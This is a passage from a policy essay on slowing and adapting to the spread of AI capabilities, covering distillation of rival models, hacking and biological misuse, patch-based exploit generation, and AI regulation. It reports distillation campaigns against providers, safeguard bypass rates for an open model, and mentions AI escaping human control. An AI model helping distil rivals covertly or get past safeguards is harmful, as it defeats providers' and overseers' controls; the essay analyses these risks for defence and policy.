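
The waiting-time formula suggests how much countermeasures could achieve. Suppose distillation saves a follower four times the computing, and the cost of a given capability falls threefold each year. Preventing distillation entirely would then set the follower back by

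ln(4) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.3 years.

Countermeasures that only halved the saving, from fourfold to twofold, would delay the follower by about seven and a half months. That is long compared with the lags of four to seven months that AISI measured, but it applies only if every good teacher model is equally well protected. The follower would regain most of its saving if one provider were careless or if an open-weight model of similar quality were available.

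The US agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious activity, which would make it harder for a distiller to move from one company to another. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the stolen data less useful, but an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. That could harm a hospital or a bank more than an open refusal would.

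### What the law can reach

Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. A company that breaks these terms can lose its account, but an American provider would find it hard to enforce the contract against a developer in China. It is also hard to call the answers stolen intellectual property, because a customer has normally paid for them and is entitled to keep them.

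SCSP argues that the law should depend on whether the copying was authorised, so that it covers systematic copying through deception but not ordinary distillation. This would protect a company that distils its own model or a university working with permission. It would be harder to apply to a developer that buys old conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but the trade in other people's conversations is much harder to catch. A rule on authorisation would therefore have to cover the resale of answers as well as the accounts used to obtain them.

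Sanctions could reach companies that American courts can't. The US government can put a foreign company on a trade blacklist, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. By June an interagency committee had judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but the Commerce Department held off listing it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies that month, and Alibaba is challenging the decision. China has warned that it will take countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

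Sanctions that also barred Americans from using the resulting models would affect American companies. Prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). They can do so lawfully because the Chinese companies have published the weights. Once the weights are public, sanctions come too late to contain the capability, though they may deter a company from distilling its next model.

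## If spread can only be delayed, what is the delay worth?

Chip controls, hosted access and measures against distillation can slow the spread of a capability, usually by months and at best by a few years. Some people want to combine these measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. Others would accept a delay and use the time to make attacks less harmful. The choice depends partly on how long it takes to repair software, stockpile masks or set up checks on laboratory supplies.

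### Lasting denial or time to prepare

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for keeping AI that could hack infrastructure or help engineer a virus away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their first measure is compute security, in which governments would track advanced chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using features such as geolocation. The second is information security, which protects model weights from theft. The third is safeguards in AI services, which they compare to the checks that lead DNA manufacturers to refuse orders for known pathogens.

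They argue that every government has an interest in denying terrorists such tools, whatever its quarrels with other governments. They acknowledge that this would be hard. Adding geolocation to a chip is an engineering task with a clear end, but they class three other tasks as "wicked problems", which keep changing as people try to solve them: getting countries to cooperate, checking customers' identities and verifying that owners have scrapped obsolete chips. Obsolete chips matter because they may be good enough to run an old but still dangerous model.

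Toner accepts most of the premises of the argument for lasting denial, namely that AI could make mass-casualty attacks easier, that enough people would try, and that one success might kill thousands or millions. Toner rejects only the conclusion, because the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. But Toner also criticises open-source advocates who stop at showing that a restriction would be draconian and futile, since this does nothing about the attack it was meant to prevent.

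Toner proposes instead treating the adaptation buffer as a deadline. The buffer opens when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and closes when the capability is widely available. In that time, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, get the best models built into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. They could prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

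Toner acknowledges that this could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Power companies might be too hard to reform in time. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner would not "particularly like our chances". The argument also covers only people misusing AI. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have often adapted to dangerous new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than humans.

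The possibility of an attack that kills millions is a reason to delay the capability and prepare for it at the same time, because either measure can fail. Someone who favours denial could make the serious objection that adaptation is a poor plan against such attacks, since a defence that stops most of them still lets one through. But a barrier can also fail. If it has a 10% chance of failing each year, the chance that it holds for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it fails because somebody publishes a model's weights, nobody can restore it.

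### Restriction without a bottleneck

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against denial in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that even limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Enforcement was feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material, which is hard to make. AI has no such physical bottleneck, since its core techniques are public and other countries can match leading models within months.

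Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to nuclear material, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch supplier. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this concentration is temporary, and that export controls only give a government time, which it must then decide how to use. It also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. That may be true of armies and economies, but it is less convincing for misuse, because a model that can barely carry out an attack is far more useful to the attacker than one that narrowly fails.

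Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government set on denying others these capabilities will need ever stronger powers. Chip controls would not be enough, so it would have to restrict open-weight models, then license access to hosted ones, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. They argue that a measure needs more justification the more of three features it has: it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens toolmakers instead of attackers, and it bypasses the normal legislative process. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

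Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a precedent. For years anybody has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders had the same programs and better access to their own code, so the programs became mainly defensive tools. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because most of those programs only find a flaw and a person must work out how to exploit it, while the newest models can carry out much of an attack themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could once take major websites offline in the early days of the internet, and they don't expect this transition to be smooth either.

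The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their essay, worries more about surprises. AI models acquire abilities their developers did not plan, and nobody can prepare specifically for an unforeseen danger. General preparations, such as backups and disease monitoring, help against some surprises. For the rest, the only warning may come while a new model is limited to its developer and a few testers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and regard it as a fairly mild intervention.

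### What can be done after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps at which a society can intervene: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Chip controls and hosted access act on the first two steps. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and acts on the last three.

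One example is a spear phishing attack on an arms manufacturer, in which a criminal sends an employee a message tailored to that person.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | The company trains it to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gains access to the model | The company hosts the model and bans abusers |
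| Use | The criminal writes to the manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: the manufacturer hides staff names and contact details, and the state punishes offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled and the criminal gets secret documents | Defence: staff training, warnings on suspicious messages, and a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | Remedy: false documents among the real ones, and incentives that keep experts from working for that state |

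The effects of measures at different steps multiply. Suppose avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success. Total damage then falls to an eighth. If cheap AI leads criminals to make four times as many attempts, the damage is still half what it was originally. This is an advantage over a barrier that has to hold everywhere, because each measure in the example is only half effective.

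Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches with cutting carbon emissions and building flood defences. Adaptation measures such as flood defences receive about 27% of the world's climate finance, according to an OECD estimate they cite. They define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure the results. They also warn that knowing what to do isn't enough, since societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood its dangers.

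### How to value a month

A simple sum shows when extra time is useful. Let W be the months between a clear forecast of a capability and the first model that has it, L the lag until anyone can get an equivalent model, and D the months a defence takes to put in place. If work starts at the forecast, society is exposed for

D − (W + L) months,

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose a defence takes 24 months, the forecast comes 6 months ahead and the lag is 5 months. The exposure is 13 months. Delaying the open model by half a year cuts it to 7, and so would forecasting the capability half a year earlier, which is why Toner recommends both. If the defence took only 9 months, it would be ready in time and further delay would add nothing against that particular attack.

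The calculation assumes that someone starts preparing when the capability is forecast. If nobody does, a delay postpones the exposure without shortening it. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record underwhelming. They explain that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and companies, while a restriction on AI developers needs only the executive branch and puts the burden on the companies that seem to have created the problem. Governments may therefore find it easier to delay the spread of a capability than to prepare for it during the delay.

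### Finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what defenders do with a head start. Its clearest success is with the Firefox browser. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that took months of skilled human work to find, and that this advantage shrinks if machines make every flaw easy to find, because defenders can then find them too.

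Mozilla has paid engineers and can send updates directly to users, but much of the world's software depends on small open-source projects, some of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source code. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had passed 1,862 reviewed findings to the maintainers, along with 3,225 that the firms had not reviewed. The table compares the November count with the one from May, which Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted at the time.

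| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a published fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a published fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. Although the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, the number still waiting for one tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of the reports are false alarms or duplicates, so the real backlog is smaller.

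Critics give a much lower number of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, with just 15 added since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its article ends by advertising its products.

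Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, so Glasswing has probably achieved more than the public record shows. But Anthropic notes that a published fix may not have reached many users.

Human labor limits both the reporting and the repair of flaws. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and about 4,100 confirmed findings do not appear among those it has passed on. Maintainers then have to understand each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes, according to a company update quoted by longform.social. Skipping the outside review moves work to the maintainers. By November, the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's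 scanner. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

VulnCheck also counted about 1,650 duplicates, and its analyst Patrick Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. If other defenders can find the same flaw, attackers with a similar model probably can too, so a head start loses value while findings wait. More money for maintainers and reviewers would therefore improve security more now than a model that finds more flaws.

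### When the fix helps the attacker

Publishing a software fix is itself dangerous because it shows skilled readers where the flaw is. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Anthropic's restricted model had turned published fixes for Windows and Firefox into working attacks. Epoch AI found that by autumn the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox fixes for about $1,000 an attack.

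Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also report, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, that each attack on Firefox took less than two days, although they had first spent more than $100,000 building the test environment and running preliminary trials. They spent a similar sum on Google Chrome without a successful attack. They therefore do not claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall. The result still weakens the case that a head start is enough, because Firefox had made the most visible use of Mythos Preview of any project.

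Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which gives attackers less time to exploit a fix before users receive it. Suppose each fix goes out in the next scheduled update and an attacker needs two days to exploit it once it is public. Users are then exposed for about 12 days on average with an update every four weeks, and for less than two days with a weekly update. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Changes like these protect users against every later model too, whereas the benefit of delaying one model's release ends when the next model appears.

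Other organisations can't move that fast. Axios notes that most attacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired. A company often has to test an update before installing it. Installation may also require shutting down a system, which a hospital can't easily do with its equipment every week.

Defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. The model's safeguards were weak. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Zhipu had held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to learn what a model can do and perhaps to warn people, but it is far less than the 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy gives maintainers.

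However, the expected wave of attacks has not appeared in public records. VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and attackers had exploited only two. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. These findings are weak evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic suggested. A month is short, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer. The exploited share may also be low partly because defenders found those flaws first.

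For cyberattacks, a delay of a few months is worth a lot to a browser maker but little to a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports or a water company with old equipment. The delay would be worth more if those who get early access also paid for repairs to software they depend on but don't own.

### Biology has a slower clock

Evaluators have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability and in hacking, but not in how much they can help with biological weapons. If the lag for biological weapons is similar, at three to ten months, it is short compared with the time most biological defences take to put in place.

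Screening DNA orders is one of the quicker measures to put in place, because many suppliers already do it voluntarily. Yet the rules President Biden ordered in October 2023 were not due to bind federally funded buyers until April 2025, about 18 months later, and the next administration ordered a revision within weeks of that date. Technical work accounted for only part of that time. If the spread of a dangerous capability had been delayed by several months, the delay would have ended while the rules were still being drafted.

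A delay in the spread of AI models can't be used to make a vaccine against a new pathogen, because that work starts only when somebody identifies the pathogen. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier research. Vaccinating half of the world's population took roughly another year. Governments can use the delay to prepare factories, trial procedures and broad-spectrum drugs, which would shorten the response to any outbreak, including a natural one.

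Stockpiles are simpler, because a mask works against many pathogens and a government can buy it in advance. Suppose a country needs a billion high-quality masks and its suppliers can deliver 50 million a month. The full stockpile would take 20 months, but a six-month delay would give the country time to buy 300 million masks, enough to protect hospital staff and other essential workers. Each extra month adds some protection even if the stockpile is never complete. Partial screening helps less, because a buyer can look for a supplier who doesn't yet screen.

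According to Toner, the biological buffer opened some time ago. In 2025 Toner cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concluded that this forecast was already clear enough to act on. Governments have had more than a year to prepare since that warning, considerably longer than the lag between a closed model and its open successor. Early warning may therefore give them more time than restricting access does.

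### What stays scarce after the model is free

Biological attacks are much easier to prevent than cyberattacks in one respect. A person who downloads a model has instructions, but must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and make difficult procedures work. Kapoor and Narayanan propose controls on these later steps, including better screening of synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps.

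Such controls can outlast control over models because each would-be attacker has to acquire materials separately, while one upload can give a model to a million people. Each purchase also gives a supplier a chance to check the buyer. There are far fewer suppliers than AI users, so a government that inspects suppliers avoids some of the rising costs that Sytsma's framework predicts for watching every actor. The checks work the same way whether the buyer learned from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

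Better screening can offset some of the risk that an AI model adds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker must plan the work, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and spread the result, with a 20% chance at each step. The chance of completing all four is 0.16%. If a model doubles the chances of good planning and of laboratory success, the total rises to 0.64%. If better screening then halves the chance of obtaining materials, the total falls to 0.32%, which is still twice the original risk. This reduction doesn't require anyone to recall the model's weights.

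Skills are a less dependable barrier than materials. The bomb programmes of the 1940s showed how slowly people acquire practical know-how, and laboratory biology also depends on it. But AI models are already good at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, so people may learn from them some of what they used to learn only from colleagues. Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings essay collection, that AI tools might also help an attacker disperse a pathogen, which would otherwise be a key bottleneck.

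Controlling materials also has weaknesses. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, observes that biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear sites because they are less large and distinctive, and that countries have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He still sees promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA-synthesis tools. Unlike uranium, a pathogen multiplies, so a single sample can be enough and controls have to work before anyone obtains it. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, expects AI-assisted design to be most dangerous where oversight of laboratories is weak and materials cross borders easily. Screening in only a few rich countries would not cover those places.

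Hacking has fewer points like these, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. The remaining physical controls are on the victim's side. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, spare capacity in essential services, and drills for restarting an electricity grid. These take money and often years to put in place. Governments could have begun most of them before any AI model could hack a network, and the measures also help during storms and ordinary equipment failures.

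## Should the law regulate the product, the model or the company?

Repairs and stockpiles reduce the harm from a capability after it has spread. Laws on AI developers are meant to work earlier, and legislators have to decide whether those laws should apply to the products people use, the models inside them, or the companies that build the models. The choice depends on how capabilities spread. If rivals can easily copy a capability, a rule about one product doesn't cover the copies. But it makes sense to put the legal duty on the provider if hosting a model controls who gets the capability.

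### Rules on models

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential case for regulating models. It identified three problems: a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse once the model is in use, and the model's capabilities spread because others can download, steal or reproduce it. A rule that starts when a product goes on sale comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights. The paper therefore called for duties to begin during development, with risk assessments, outside scrutiny and registration, and perhaps eventually a licence for the most capable models.

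One model can underlie thousands of products, so testing the model once is also cheaper than testing each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that supporters of model rules argue these rules put the burden on developers and leave customers free to use AI as they see fit. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves prefer rules on companies.

### Rules on products and uses

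In a 2026 post for Truth on the Market, a blog of the International Center for Law and Economics, Stout argues that the law should "police the API, not the model". A company that runs a hosted service sees new accounts, payments, proxies and patterns of requests long before any regulator could. Economists call such a company the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply.

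Stout applies this to the American accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, Moonshot got those answers through fraudulent accounts, so the failure was in a hosted service's security. Restricting open models in response would protect the careless provider from competition and leave the public with the remaining risk. This is a good argument about how copying starts, but it is weaker once a copy is public and no provider is watching the requests. For that situation, Stout relies on giving defenders cheap open models of their own.

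Other laws of this type regulate what customers do with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Such a law covers far more people than a law on developers, and most of them cannot detect a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training.

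Use rules also add little against deliberate attackers. Hacking a hospital and making a biological weapon are crimes already, with or without AI.

### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers based on their size. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

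Some supporters of regulating the company compare AI with medicines and banking. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after shipping it. Bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on monitoring, security and updates that the company can change at any time.

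Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Rules for companies can cover both dangers. Developers also constantly adjust and combine their models, so a law that applies to each "new model" has to define how much change makes a model new. A law on companies could avoid this by requiring regular reports on any major capability the company has found in the models it is training, storing or selling.

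A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot in so small an industry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take proliferation more seriously. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who build or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on owning capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They recommend a massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, which is close to Toner's view.

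The earlier cost estimates suggest how soon the gap would open. If the cost of a capability falls threefold each year, a capability that once took a $1 billion budget comes within reach of a $200 million budget after

ln(5) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.5 years.

A company with that smaller budget would be outside the law.

### Four cases

The table applies each approach to four kinds of model. "Domestic" means that the developer is in the country that makes the law.

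| Case | Rules on models | Rules on products and uses | Rules on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted domestic product, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 | Regulators can require tests before sale and order a withdrawal later | The provider must screen requests and watch for abuse | They cover the provider's security, staff and monitoring, if it is large enough |
| Domestic open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 | Tests help if they come before publication | They reach businesses that build on the model, but hardly affect a private user who ignores the law | They reach a large developer before it publishes, but miss a small one |
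| Foreign open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developer may ignore them, and copies are already in the country | They can keep the model out of government contracts and some businesses | The developer is mostly out of reach |
| Model used only by its developer, such as OpenAI's Astra in August 2026 | They work if they apply from training onwards, not from sale | There is no customer and usually no product | They can cover theft, sabotage and internal use |

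All three approaches can work for a hosted product because someone controls the servers. The American order of June 2026 applied to two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could comply by switching them off.

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so nearly all the value of a rule on open-weight models comes from what it requires before publication. Requiring somebody to test the model before then matters more than whether the rule applies to the model or to its developer.

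The approaches differ most when a company uses a model only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets and never sells it. A product law might not apply until something had gone wrong. Yet a thief could copy that model's weights as easily as those of a model on sale, and news of its abilities could still encourage rivals.

Foreign open-weight models are the hardest case for all three approaches, and they are also the most likely way for an amateur to get a dangerous capability. Company rules can help a lot if a government's main fear is theft from leading laboratories, but all three approaches will help much less against a criminal using a year-old model downloaded from abroad.

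### Why a compute threshold misses later models

Laws on models have to specify which models they cover, and most have done so by training compute. One advantage of this measure is that developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could track which companies were preparing large training runs by the resources they needed, and could roughly predict what a run of that size would produce.

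California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million, so that the law would not extend to ordinary models as computing became cheaper. No research showed that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that most supporters treated the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

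A fixed number of operations does not correspond to a fixed ability for long. By the waiting-time formula, with operations in place of cost, new models of the same ability fall below the legal threshold after

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(a) years,

where C is the number of operations that the first model needed, T is the threshold, and a is the factor by which better algorithms cut the operations needed each year.

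Suppose the first model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶, and a is 2.7, the estimate for language models given earlier. After about 1.1 years, a newcomer could match the first model without reaching the threshold. If training on a stronger model's answers cut the operations needed by a factor of four, the newcomer would need only 7.5 × 10²⁵ and would be below the threshold from the start.

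The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations falls between Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴, and Anson Ho's speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, 4 × 10²⁵. On these figures, only o1, a closed model, would be above the threshold, even though R1 came close to it on several benchmarks and anyone could download R1.

Regulators can update the threshold, but a single number can't track both a fixed level of ability and the frontier. To keep covering the same level of ability, they would have to divide the threshold by about 2.7 every year. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be down to 7 × 10²³, little more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the law would cover many harmless models. To keep covering only the frontier, they would have to multiply the threshold by about four every year, because the largest training runs have grown that fast.

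Training compute has also become a weaker guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. A limit on training compute also ignores the computing that reasoning models spend on each question, and the possibility of dozens of small models working together on one task. Training compute is also difficult to count, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed runs or the computing that another model used to write the training data.

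A law could name dangerous capabilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would make the law apply. That objection is weaker if someone else does the testing. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk and update it as models change. If the aim is to control a fixed capability, a capability-based definition is better than counting operations, but it requires tests that can recognise the capability, including in little-known models.

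### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by their use, so a program that ranks job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and the model behind it could do both tasks and many others. Legislators then added duties for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

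The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. A foreign developer has the same duties when it puts a model on the European market. So on paper the Act covers three of the four cases, but a model that its developer uses only internally can largely stay outside it.

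The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would be too late for copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

The Act's definition of a high-capability model creates a second problem. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no fixed level, so the standard rises as those models improve. In 2028 a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills may be far behind the best. Its capabilities would then no longer count as high-impact, although it could break into the same unrepaired networks. The compute threshold might still cover it, and Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and chips. If the Commission wants to deal with misuse, it will have to lower the threshold even as the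 best models improve.

### California, New York and the adequacy gap

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a milder law, SB 53, whose duties depend on both the model and the company. In force since January 2026, it covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California's law therefore covers internal use better than Europe's does.

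New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Unusually, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This provision would have covered a major model that a large company trained on a rival's answers, but not models like the small ones DeepSeek distilled from R1, whose extra training cost very little. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

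Illinois has since passed a similar statute, SB 315. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, none of the three states requires a company's safety plan to be good enough. A state can punish a company for breaking the commitments in its plan, but the company decides what those commitments are. The group also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years.

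The main benefit of these laws for controlling the spread of capabilities is the information they give states. A state might learn from an incident report that somebody has stolen a model's weights, but the report doesn't stop the thief from using them. All three states also have little practical power over a Chinese developer with no office or assets in America, even if its model meets their legal definitions. The Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, so California at least has a regular chance to check whether the 10²⁶ threshold still covers the right models.

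### The White House's voluntary reviews

At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber skills. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could volunteer their models for review. Basing the decision on what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold.

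But the resulting framework leaves out the models that are hardest to control. It covers only closed models and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A closed model can undergo a 30-day period of government tests before release, during which the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Open-weight models skip these tests even though, unlike closed models, they can't be withdrawn after release.

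The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. This argument does not apply to American companies that publish weights, since officials could ask them for early copies of their models as easily as they ask Anthropic or OpenAI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

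The exemption also gives open-weight developers a commercial advantage. A frontier model typically loses half its market share in 12 weeks, so a closed developer delayed by 30 days could lose about a fifth of the share it would otherwise start with. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because a company can do some of its own testing during the review.

It is not clear how voluntary the reviews are. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. That fits the order against Fable 5 and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September, a month after officials finished the testing framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it, so outsiders could not compare such decisions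 with the rules.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Congress has not yet replaced these arrangements with a binding law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Under the bill, outside evaluators would use set standards to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. If the bill doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

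In October, Politico published a confidential draft of another bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

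The word "imminent" matters most for open weights, because an order would fully work only before publication. A person might strip out a published model's safeguards and use it in an attack months later, so a court ruling the day before publication might well decide that no attack was imminent. With a hosted model, the government could wait for clearer evidence and still have it switched off.

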